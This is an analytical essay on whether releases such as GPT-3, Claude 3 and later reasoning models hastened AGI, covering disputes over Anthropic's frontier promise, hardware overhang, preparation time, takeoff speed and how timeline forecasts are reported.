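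The release brings AGI more than three months closer only if it causes something that would otherwise have happened much later or never. If the 20% rise in spending is permanent and would never have happened without the release, and AGI would otherwise have been ten years away, then AGI comes about ten and a half months sooner. The rise is the same size as before, and only the baseline has changed.

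So the disagreement between Karnofsky and the commenter depends on whether Anthropic merely brought money and effort forward or added some that would never have come. Most of the effects the commenter listed in support of a lower bound only bring money and effort forward, and Karnofsky's reply to them is sound. But the commenter also argued that one more leading company shows investors that it is possible to compete and so encourages others to enter, which would add money and effort. Karnofsky did not respond to this argument. If it is right, Anthropic's existence could have brought AGI forward by many months even if it hardly changed the release date of any single product.

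The claim was about the date of transformative AI, but the evidence was about the release dates of products. Neither the commenter nor Karnofsky dropped the claim. The commenter conceded that the inference was a leap, while Karnofsky gave reasons for rejecting the lower bound but no estimate of his own. Karnofsky said he put more weight on a change since mid-2022, when worry about this kind of acceleration had made him think much worse of having a careful company at the frontier. Once ChatGPT was out, he thought such a company could do little further harm in this way. That is a reason to support such a company from 2023 onwards, but it has no bearing on how much Anthropic had already brought forward the date of transformative AI. He did at least present it as a change of view and explain it.

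### What Anthropic had said about the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family of models and said that the largest, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". This surprised many people who worked on AI safety, because they believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier (the level of the best existing models). They had understood the promise as a way to avoid provoking rivals into moving faster. The argument that followed was mainly about whether Anthropic had made such a promise and whether Claude 3 broke it.

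The public record contains nothing so definite. In a podcast interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations, and that companies should not stir up excitement about the latest advances. He also said safety research needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. In a 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic said it had held back the first Claude for research and begun deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 made further scaling depend on safety measures, but readers who went back to it found no rule about staying behind competitors. A leaked presentation to investors, by contrast, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone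 to catch up.

The stronger versions of the promise come from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood from Amodei that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer known as Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed policy, under which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, waiting for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up. A critic of the company reported in 2025 that another early investor, Nishad Singh, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

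An Anthropic employee disputed this in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defence of the release posted in April 2024. He wrote that he had talked regularly with senior staff before he joined and had never heard them make such a promise. They had said they wanted to think carefully about when to release models, which he took as general thoughts about strategy. He attributed the rest to an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it. Another participant replied that a different member of staff had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the first employee thought this referred to the same general remarks.

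Repetition can explain why so many people believed there was a promise, but not why Moskovitz and Gwern did, since both had talked to Amodei themselves. Their accounts also fit Anthropic's first two public models, which were weaker than GPT-4. Most likely, Amodei described a real intention and at least one listener took it for a commitment. Without a record of what he said, it is impossible to tell whether he encouraged that interpretation.

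### Four ways to break the same promise

Even people who accepted that there had been a promise disagreed about what would break it. In Gwern's version, Anthropic could build the best model in the world as long as it did not release it. Moskovitz's version allowed even a release unless it advanced the frontier "meaningfully", which shifted the argument to benchmark scores.

The benchmark scores were weaker evidence that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier than Anthropic's announcement suggested. The announcement's main table compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and a footnote said that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version. A reader who collected the published results found that OpenAI's November 2023 version beat Opus on every benchmark with results for both. Opus probably led on a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published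 the newer GPT-4's result on it. On another reader's collection of 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. One person had argued from the scores that Claude 3 was not a substantial advance, but after using it for a day, they found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics and decided that it advanced the frontier "at least a little".

Other critics thought Anthropic's advertising settled the matter. They argued that if Claude 3 was better than its rivals, Anthropic had misled people about its intentions, and if it was not, the announcement was misleading. Some commenters treated the claims as ordinary marketing, which is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about ChatGPT a year earlier, replied that outsiders could hardly hold an organisation to anything if its public statements did not count as evidence.

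The critics raised both advertising and benchmark scores from the start, so it would be unfair to say that they turned to advertising only after the scores failed to support their case. Public perception is also relevant if the promise was meant to avoid a race, because competitors react to headlines and lost customers as well as to test results. One commentator thought that the coverage of Claude 3 had put OpenAI under pressure to release its next model quickly. If the worry is instead that rivals will copy new techniques, what the model can do and how much Anthropic publishes about it matter more.

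*Anthropic AI made the right call* was one of the few contributions to ask how the release would affect AI development as a whole, and it concluded that the release would slow it down. If OpenAI had a monopoly on the best model, investors could expect high prices and large profits. With several equal companies, they cannot tell who will win, and they expect lower profits from whoever does. So instead of giving X to OpenAI, they might give X/3 each to OpenAI and Anthropic, reducing the total by a third. The fractions are only illustrative, and the argument omits that a company under threat may spend more to stay ahead. Some of Anthropic's money might also have gone to other laboratories, such as Google's, if Anthropic had not existed. Still, most of the critics took for granted that the release did not slow AI development, although a release can have that effect.

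Others complained that this defence missed the point, because they were accusing Anthropic of misleading people. They had a case, and most participants in a poll did not think that releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI. But because the argument was about honesty, hardly anybody asked how much sooner AGI would come because of Claude 3, although the date of AGI was the reason the promise would have mattered. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate in weeks or months. The original claim was that Anthropic had broken a promise, and the evidence consisted of remembered conversations, test scores and advertisements. The critics never gave up the claim, and Anthropic's staff never accepted it.

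Anthropic's later models went well beyond Claude 3, and its defenders moved on to arguing that a company at the frontier does more good than harm. Karnofsky, by then an employee, said in a 2025 interview that only a competitive company at the frontier can reduce the risks of AI in certain ways, and that critics who think its part in the race cancels out its research misunderstand the situation. He may be right, but this does not answer whether the company once intended to stay behind. Asked about this at a social event, some employees said that staying behind had never been an explicit policy, though the company might have been generally trying to do so a couple of years earlier. Late in 2025 critics were still asking the company's leaders to say publicly whether the policy had changed. Anthropic could have revised its position openly in a few sentences, by saying what it had intended in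 2022, when it stopped intending it, and why.

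## GPT-3 and early language models: from the date of AGI to preparation time and takeoff speed

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, published a long criticism of Anthropic's founders, including their earlier work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues had scaled up OpenAI's language models, reaching GPT-3 in 2020. Ellen wrote that this had "shortened timelines so much that no other actions taken could compensate". He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He pointed out that even after GPT-3 came out, Google's head of AI research had failed to persuade the company's executives to invest more heavily in language models.

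One reader disagreed, saying that it was very good that people who worry about AI work at the leading companies and that critics care too much about small changes to the date of AGI. When Ellen asked what difference those people had made, he conceded that GPT-3 had "clearly accelerated timelines" and had brought no direct benefit for safety. He added that Ellen could accuse him of "shifting the goalposts", because he now wanted to argue that the sooner GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, the better. He argued that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed, the leading companies would not care about the risks, and that once somebody did scale up language models, everything would happen much faster because chips would have improved in the meantime.

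Ellen replied that the boom after ChatGPT had led Nvidia and other firms to invest more in new chips and chip-making capacity. He admitted that he did not know how to model this. The reader agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips, but still thought that earlier language models mean an earlier AGI and a slower takeoff. He cared more about takeoff speed, because a slow takeoff gives people longer to work with systems that are nearly AGI. Those who regard safety as a theoretical problem, separate from any particular AI system, have more reason to care about when AGI arrives.

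The reader's two reasons rely on different comparisons. His point about careless companies compares the actual world with one in which the three careful companies never existed. But OpenAI could have existed and released GPT-3 a few years later, and the same people would still have been in charge. Only the argument about chips, and the value he placed on time with advanced systems, can show that it was better to release GPT-3 earlier rather than later.

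### When useful safety work could begin

Two people had developed this argument more fully in May 2023, in the comments on a post in which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch set out his priorities. Critch wrote that people vilified OpenAI too much. He thought its products had done good because they were useful and fallible enough for the public to discuss AI in concrete terms. A critic of the company replied that these benefits did not make up for "burning" three to seven years of the time before AGI. That range was his rough guess at how much later somebody else would have built a product like ChatGPT, rather than an estimate of how much sooner AGI would arrive.

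A supporter of OpenAI doubted that a longer wait for language models would have added much useful time, because he thought most safety research done before people understood them would have been a dead end. He said older writing on AI safety had assumed that an AGI's mind would work more like a computer program than like a human mind. Language models made that assumption look doubtful and gave researchers something to experiment on.

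The critic restated this view to check that he had understood it. He wrote that what matters is preparation time, which starts when people can make "real technical headway" on the problem, not when they first notice it. On this view, language models may have brought AGI closer, but they also let preparation start earlier. Without them, it might have started just before AGI or not at all. The supporter said that the summary was exactly right.

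Whether OpenAI had added any preparation time then depended on how the arrival of language models is related to the arrival of AGI. The critic listed the possibilities:

- AGI might have come without language models before it, in which case building them early created preparation time that might never have existed;
- language models always come a certain number of years before AGI;
- language models always come first, but the gap can vary, so OpenAI may have made it longer or shorter.

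He thought a roughly fixed gap was closest to the truth, because language models are impressive and practical enough to drive the development of AGI. If he was right, the supporter's argument fails. For example, if AGI always follows language models by ten years, models in 2020 lead to AGI in 2030, and models in 2025 lead to AGI in 2035. Researchers have ten years between language models and AGI in both cases, and the earlier start only removes five years from the time before language models.

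If the gap can vary, an invented example gives a different result. In the actual world, language models arrive in 2020 and AGI in 2030. In the baseline, language models arrive in 2025 and AGI in 2032. The early models bring AGI two years closer, yet preparation time is ten years in the actual world and only seven in the baseline. One side can correctly say that the models cost the world two years, and the other that they gained it three. In general, if useful work starts with language models,

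preparation time gained = years by which language models came sooner − acceleration effect

Here that is 5 − 2 = 3. With a fixed gap the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

The formula treats the years before language models as worthless, which is roughly the supporter's view. Someone who values them more can count each one as a fraction *w* of a later year. The early models then add three good years and remove five weaker ones, so the net gain is 3 − 5*w*. At *w* = 0.1, the world gains two and a half years' worth of work. At *w* = 0.6 it breaks even, and at *w* = 1 it loses two years, which is the acceleration effect again. The two sides could therefore accept every date in the example and still disagree about whether the early models helped.

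People who have estimated the value of preparation time tend to guess that time with advanced systems is worth about ten times as much as time without them. They have little evidence beyond the slow progress of safety research before GPT-3. One argument for giving the earlier years more weight is that researchers need time to discard bad theories and form better ones, even with more people or better models. If they had to work through some of the older ideas before they could use language models well, the early years were worth more than they seemed.

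The argument from preparation time also supports building a model more than releasing one. Another participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that safety researchers were already doing good work on OpenAI's earlier models before ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT changed their research little but brought in money and attention that shortened the time they had left. If he was right, the preparation period began with GPT-3 rather than ChatGPT.

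The gap also matters for public awareness. Critch credited OpenAI with alerting people to the risks. One participant passed on an objection from a private discussion that without GPT-4, everything might have happened later, including public alarm. People would then have had the same warning, relative to AI progress, as they have now.

### How unused hardware could cause a burst

Why would the gap be shorter if language models came later? The usual answer is hardware overhang, and the argument goes like this:

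1. Chips improve and get cheaper whether or not anybody is training large language models.
2. If companies start scaling up language models later, they can therefore buy much more computing power at once.
3. They then pass in a short time through levels of capability that would otherwise have taken years.
4. Researchers and governments get less experience with each level before the next one arrives.
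5. Time with advanced systems is worth more than time before them, so it can be worth having AGI sooner in order to avoid the burst.

OpenAI used this argument to defend its strategy. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), the company said that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one because it gives people time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that many at the company thought "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" were the safest combination, partly because AGI would then arrive with less of a compute overhang. (Compute is the field's word for computing power.)

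Two outsiders tried to state the case as strongly as they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They granted that a late AGI with a slow takeoff would be safer still, so an early AGI is preferable only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Besides citing the overhang, they suggested that waiting would make it harder for companies to coordinate, since in 2023 there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most openly in favour of safety work. This second argument has little to do with hardware, and it weakens if early success draws in more competitors, as critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say it did.

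People define "overhang" differently. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman reported that his friends gave different definitions when he asked, and he recommended avoiding the term or defining it each time. Many of them took it to mean that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this definition was useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. He preferred to say there is an overhang to the extent that companies could quickly scale up their largest training runs.

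By that definition, Altman's claim looks backwards. In April 2023, Stein-Perlman estimated that the computing for a language model's final training run cost about $40 million, when the big technology companies were worth about $1 trillion. They could have spent far more almost immediately, so the overhang was already large, and he expected it to shrink as their spending rose. An AGI that arrived very soon would therefore have had a larger overhang than one that arrived after spending had caught up.

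One of Stein-Perlman's readers suggested a definition of "overhang" that would make Altman right. Once AGI exists, AI may help improve its software, and the overhang is how much more intelligence the better software could get from the same computing power. The reader thought that an earlier AGI clearly means a smaller overhang in this sense, presumably because its builders would have less computing power for the better software to use.

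The word has also referred to how little computing power it takes to run a model compared with training it. A reader of AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. According to a reply on the AI Impacts blog, a single training run could take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's weights being able to use it at scale. Such a sudden jump would be dangerous whether AGI comes early or late.

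The third step of the argument assumes that companies can immediately turn extra chips into better models. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Stein-Perlman considered whether a laboratory that pauses large training runs later catches up with where it would have been, or resumes at the old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. He expected an outcome in between, but gave reasons to doubt a full recovery. Engineers learn from each training run how to do a bigger one. AI products also bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and data, and AI tools speed up research. A world without GPT-3 would have lacked much of this, so a company that started in 2025 could not have started at the level the actual world had reached.

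History offers little support for a burst either. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that stopped advancing for some years while their inputs kept improving, then advanced quickly until they were back on their old trend. He concluded, in short, that there were none. Land speed records partly caught up, but few people put much effort into them. US naval tonnage between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the pattern, and international politics largely determines how many ships a country builds. This makes a large burst in AI less likely but does not rule it out, because few technologies have an input that improves during a pause as chips do.

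Some who accept the argument expect only a partial effect. One defender thought it plausible that making AI look a year better today brings AGI forward by half a year, because other processes also drive progress. At that rate, getting language models five years sooner brings AGI two and a half years closer and adds two and a half years of preparation time, close to the invented example. A reader of the 2023 case for short timelines applied the same ratio to a pause, estimating that a six-month delay now would take away about three months later, when AI is more capable. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile unless a later month is more than twice as valuable as a month now.

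### Takeoff speed and the arrival date

An overhang before AGI shortens preparation time, while an overhang when AGI arrives affects what comes afterwards. Ellen's reader used "takeoff" for both periods, but the benefit he named, more time with systems that are nearly AGI, comes from longer preparation time. Others measure takeoff from AGI to systems far beyond it. A comment on *Taboo "compute overhang"* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for what follows AGI, while Paul Christiano argued that takeoff begins earlier.

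Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI would transform the world before AGI arrives. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, saying that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later. Both descriptions can be true, since Christiano was measuring how long before AGI the effects come, while Yudkowsky was measuring how far they are from the present.

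Ellen's point about chips matters most for the time after AGI. Using the dates from the invented example, suppose the hardware available for AI grows by 40% a year without a language model boom and doubles every year with one. In the actual world, the boom lasts from 2020 to 2030, and hardware grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the baseline, it grows slowly for five years and quickly for seven, by a factor of 1.4⁵ × 2⁷, or about 690. So the earlier AGI has about one and a half times as much hardware available, which would make takeoff faster, other things being equal. But if hardware grows by only 60% a year during the boom, the earlier AGI has about a quarter less hardware than the later one.

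The growth rates are invented, but they show that the relationship the reader called unaffected can reverse. He needed to argue that the boom had added less hardware by the time of AGI than the delay would have. Altman's plans made this harder to believe. OpenAI's case for speed relied on hardware being scarce, but Ellen noted that once chips became scarce, Altman asked the United Arab Emirates to invest massively in making more.

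Takeoff speed also depends on why AGI comes early. If researchers discover that AGI takes less computing power than they thought, it arrives sooner and takeoff is probably faster too, because the hardware for many more copies already exists. Early AGI goes with a slow takeoff only if it comes early for other reasons, such as companies starting to use the available chips sooner. One reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Companies can choose only whether to go faster, he wrote, and the effect of that choice depends on the technology.

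He then made up some odds of humanity surviving. If the technology allows a fast takeoff and safety is hard, going faster might reduce the chance from 1% to 0%. If hardware has a large influence and safety is merely tricky, going faster might raise it from 5% to 50%. Anyone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should want companies to hurry, because that raises the average chance from 3% to 25%. That result depends almost entirely on the jump to 50%, for which he gave no evidence.

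A slower takeoff could make AGI safer or more dangerous. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, argued that it would give far more people time to work on the problem, and that they might do hundreds of times as much work as had been done before. They also expected it to leave more companies with AGI, and could not say whether this was good overall. One commenter on Altman's statement worried that a slower takeoff would put companies under more pressure to deploy unsafe systems, and tentatively preferred a late AGI with a fast takeoff. A later essay by felipecalerof, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, adds that time spent close to dangerous capabilities gives thieves longer to steal a model, and can do net harm if nobody uses it to prepare.

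### From "sooner" to "worse"

Christiano had taken a more careful position in a 2022 comment about OpenAI. He thought the company had meaningfully hastened powerful AI and had not taken this harm seriously enough. He also thought, in hindsight, that the hardware overhang was real, and that faster progress meant companies would build AI while it was still expensive, which would slow later progress. He guessed that this did more good than all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier.

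A reader could not see how this fitted with Christiano's view that the argument for going faster was wrong. Christiano replied that the overhang outweighed the loss of safety work in those years, but that acceleration had other, larger harms, such as giving the safety community less time to grow. He still thought OpenAI's critics exaggerated the harm. He guessed that a year of acceleration reduced humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, and he left open whether OpenAI's other effects were good or bad.

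In his comment, he distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate when they use the word "accelerated": that AGI comes sooner, that its coming sooner does harm, and that the development was bad on balance. People in these discussions disagreed about these claims.

| Who, and about what | Does AGI come sooner? | Does that do harm? | Good on balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen, on scaling up GPT | Yes | Yes | No |
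| Ellen's reader, on GPT-3 and GPT-4 | Yes | Less than a slower takeoff does good | Yes |
| The critic under Critch's post, on OpenAI | Yes, by three to seven years | Yes | Probably not |
| Christiano, on OpenAI | Yes | Yes, but less than critics say | Left open |

All four agree that GPT-3 brought AGI closer, so more evidence of this would not resolve their disagreement, though evidence about the size of the effect might. Likewise, evidence that GPT-3 had good effects would not show that it left the date of AGI unchanged. Christiano again separated these questions in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), where he argued that publishing what language models can do reduces risk significantly, but said that it might also increase investment in AI.

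The claim that an earlier AGI is worse needs its own argument. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several reasons people have given for denying it, including that faster work makes progress smoother (the overhang argument) and that safety work done far in advance is nearly useless. Whether the first is right depends on hardware and how companies respond to it, while the second depends on how much of the older safety research has turned out to be useful. Refuting the overhang argument therefore does not show that safety work done in the years before GPT-3 was useful.

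### A concession without a number

Ellen first claimed that scaling up GPT had hastened AGI so much that nothing could make up for it. His reader offered evidence about chips and time with advanced systems, which bear on takeoff speed and preparation time. The reader conceded that GPT-3 had hastened AGI, said that he was changing the criterion and gave his reason. This was an open revision, although he described it as moving the goalposts. The two went on to dispute the second half of Ellen's claim, that nothing could compensate.

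But the concession was too easy, because neither man said how much sooner AGI would come as a result of GPT-3. Ellen's estimate of a few years was for a product like ChatGPT, not for AGI. If GPT-3 brought language models forward by several years and AGI by only a few months, it added a lot of preparation time. If it brought both forward equally, it added none, and the reader loses the main reason for welcoming it.

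By 2026 the argument from preparation time had come to favour delay. Researchers already have language models to study, so each further year before AGI gives them another year to prepare. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the proposal with five others, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare. This follows if the work can start now, but those who think the most useful work has to wait for more advanced systems need to be more careful about when the delay comes. Stein-Perlman's *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) distinguishes the total time before dangerous systems from "crunch time", the part shortly before they arrive. Slowing down too early can lengthen the total time but shorten crunch time, if companies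 partly catch up afterwards. His readers asked how anyone would recognise crunch time, and some thought it had already begun.

OpenAI's emphasis has also changed. In a September 2026 essay published by OpenAI, its chief scientist called for "extreme caution" and said the company would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. He also wrote that growing computing power drives progress in AI, which is a premise of the overhang argument. If companies stop large training runs while chips keep accumulating, they could later make up some of the lost ground quickly. According to Stein-Perlman's analysis, this would happen only if the restrictions ended suddenly or companies found a way around them. A limit on training that rises gradually would avoid most of this rapid catch-up.

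## Reasoning models, GPT-5 and the difference between a new forecast and a new date

When Ellen's reader conceded that GPT-3 had "clearly accelerated timelines", he meant that AGI would come sooner because of it. People have since said similar things about ChatGPT and many later models, often because forecasters had changed their forecasts. But forecasters also do this when they learn something from a model that was already true, or when they find a mistake in their calculations, and neither changes when AGI will arrive.

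### What forecasters learned from ChatGPT

Early in 2022 one forecaster offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. By December he had changed his mind, and he listed his reasons in *Updating my AI timelines*. He had thought that language models would struggle to reason through many steps, since one mistake can ruin everything after it. Using ChatGPT and similar models persuaded him that this was less of an obstacle than he had believed. But he added that the change reflected "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than major new capabilities in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. He had tried GPT-3 and never found a prompt that made it hold a sensible conversation, so he had underestimated what it could do with the right prompt or some further training.

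His other reasons had even less to do with ChatGPT. He had built a forecasting model, which gave a median of 2037. He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of the 20 he had once imagined, and he had noticed that almost everyone else was moving their dates earlier. He also gave more weight to the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, but he did not say that ChatGPT had made progress faster.

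It can be hard to tell a new ability from one that people have only just noticed. A reader of his post thought ChatGPT was more capable because it could answer a question that an earlier OpenAI model had got wrong, about two people throwing rocks at a window. Another reader later asked the earlier model the same question twice. It answered correctly without the words "Let us think" and wrongly with them, but two tries are weak evidence of whether it already had the ability.

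In another discussion at the time, one person had hardly changed their date for AGI but now expected "semi-transformational narrow AI" sooner, because ChatGPT was already forcing teachers to rethink homework and exams. If this person had said only that their timelines had shortened, most listeners would have assumed they meant AGI. Another person had also barely changed their date, but said short timelines had begun to feel "a lot more real".

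### Reasoning models and the forecasts of early 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It announced a stronger one, o3, in December. A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published most of its method.

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a forum post from January 2025, reports that nearly everyone its writer knew of who had thought AGI was far off now expected it within five years. Since 2023, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had moved her date for the automation of 99% of remote jobs at least five years earlier. But the medians on two forecasting sites, both around 2030, had not moved much in recent months.

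Some readers of the post did argue about the date itself. One thought DeepSeek would delay AGI. He compared AI to drug development, where investors would stop funding new drugs if a company could copy a rival's product and give it away. He added that OpenAI had already cut its prices twice since DeepSeek's release. Others replied that demand for AI grows as it gets cheaper, so total spending could rise. The first reader doubted this, because prices had already fallen tenfold and few customers seemed to notice. He thought quality was holding AI back, and that lower prices would not improve it.

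Another reader estimated that DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, got about 15 times as much out of its computing power as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Dario Amodei had estimated that efficiency usually improves fourfold a year. At that rate, the field would make a fifteenfold gain in about two years without DeepSeek. The reader expected other companies to discover most of DeepSeek's techniques by 2028, in time for the largest planned training systems, and concluded that DeepSeek would have only a small acceleration effect on later progress.

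The same argument is harder to make for o1. DeepSeek matched it about four months after the preview, and according to the post, several ways of training such models seem to work about equally well. Both suggest that somebody else would soon have built a reasoning model. But copying a method is easier once another company has shown that it works, so we can't infer from the speed of the copying how long the discovery would have taken.

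### Longer forecasts in late 2025

In the second half of 2025, forecasts moved the other way. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice, attributed the change to what people had learned about reasoning models. Companies had trained these models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many people had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly did not. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving the models longer to think. Companies had been able to increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to give every question ten minutes or a hundred.

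On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the "first general AI system" moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. It would be odd to conclude that the models of 2025 delayed AGI by more than two years. An employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that he now expected AGI later because he had learned that one route to very fast progress was closed, as it always had been. By the same reasoning, the shift to earlier forecasts after o1 and o3 is no better evidence that those models brought AGI closer.

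### GPT-5 and "imminent" AGI

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official working on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now "effectively proven wrong". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied that this depends on what "imminent" means. He thought Krishnan's view was reasonable if it means within six months or a year, because GPT-5 gave some idea of what OpenAI was preparing. But policy has to consider a longer period, and he thought Krishnan was wrong to rule out AGI within the next several years.

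A single disappointing model can make a forecast that AGI will arrive soon less likely, but it cannot prove the forecast wrong. Suppose an official thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, and that GPT-5 is twice as likely to disappoint if AGI is more than three years away. After a disappointing release, she should lower her estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 2), or about 18%. That is a large drop, but an 18% chance still warrants a good deal of preparation.

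GPT-5 may have been even less informative. One observer pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name to o3 four months earlier, or waited four months and given it to the experimental model that had just reached gold-medal standard in the mathematics olympiad. Part of the disappointment was therefore about which model got the name. Others thought GPT-5 fitted the existing trend and that nobody needed to change their forecast much.

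Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote in the *New York Times* that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". Mowshowitz called this a subtle shift of the goalposts, because he took "by 2027" to mean before the end of 2026, while the forecasters Marcus seemed to have in mind had described AGI during 2027 as a possibility. When somebody asked Marcus about a range of 4 to 15 years, he said he might agree to 8 to 15. Mowshowitz's own loosely held guess was 2031, so the two differed by perhaps five years. Mowshowitz thought even Marcus's range was soon enough that governments should respond urgently.

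A disappointing model could in principle delay AGI by frightening investors, but Mowshowitz noted that the value of AI companies was still rising. Krishnan's claim was about whether AGI was near, not whether the model would delay it, and his evidence was the reception of one product. With no date attached to "imminent", nobody can score the claim. Even the one-year version would be hard to settle, because there was still no agreed test for AGI thirteen months after GPT-5, when OpenAI's president said of GPT-6 Astra that he thought AGI was here.

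### Shorter forecasts again in 2026

80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of the pessimism on 29 January 2026 and added an update in February because forecasts were suddenly short again. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, both much better at programming, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become very popular over the winter holidays. But 80,000 Hours added that nobody yet knew whether the underlying progress had sped up. Models might just have become good enough to be worth using at work, in which case adoption would jump even if the technology was improving at the same pace.

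Both companies also said that their new models had helped build themselves. If so, the models could have brought AGI closer rather than only changing people's minds about how close it was. To show this, the companies would need evidence of how fast their research goes with and without the models, which forecasts cannot provide.

### Three ways to report one forecast

A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive can give the single most likely year (the *mode*), the date by which the chance reaches 50% (the *median*), or the chance that AGI comes by a particular year. The forecaster who changed his mind in December 2022 gave a median of 2047 but a mode around 2035, both for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%. His median was later because the event could not come much before the 2030s but might come very late. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that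 computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the late part of a forecast over an even longer period.

The three summaries can also move in different directions on the same news. Suppose a forecaster learns that models have become excellent at tasks with checkable answers, but that the skill doesn't carry over to other work. She thinks this may or may not be enough for AGI, so she now gives more weight to very early dates and to late ones. Her numbers (invented) might be:

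| Year in which AGI arrives | Chance before the news | Chance after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 12% |
| 2028 | 15% | 22% |
| 2029 | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | 15% | 5% |
| 2031 | 10% | 5% |
| 2032 | 10% | 6% |
| Later, spread over many years | 20% | 40% |

Her most likely year for AGI moves earlier, from 2029 to 2028, and the chance she gives to AGI by the end of 2028 rises from 25% to 34%. But her median moves later, from 2030 to 2031. A newspaper could accurately report either that she expects AGI sooner or that she expects it later, depending on which figure it used.

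In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research in 2027. When the group released a new forecasting model at the end of the year, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the reports compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a date that the new model gave for median assumptions. Some also mistook a date based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's own. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 when the scenario came out to December 2030 by January 2026.

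### When the event changes

AI Futures Project also lists the two men's earlier medians. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, a change of 43 years in about four. Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the group had corrected its own model. That part of the change did not depend on anything happening outside the group. The list also combines forecasts of different events. In November 2020 Kokotajlo was forecasting a "point of no return", and in November 2023 the automation of 99% of remote jobs, but the group uses both as medians for AGI.

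The group changed a criterion more deliberately in April 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an *Automated Coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. To estimate the date, it extends the trend in models' time horizons until they reach the length such an AI would need. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

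The cut probably explains only three to six months of a change of about a year and a half. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. The true figure may be lower, because the group's model allows later doublings to come faster. In a comparison that Lifland posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the Automated Coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. That is about seven doublings at two months each, and at that speed the cut would save about three months.

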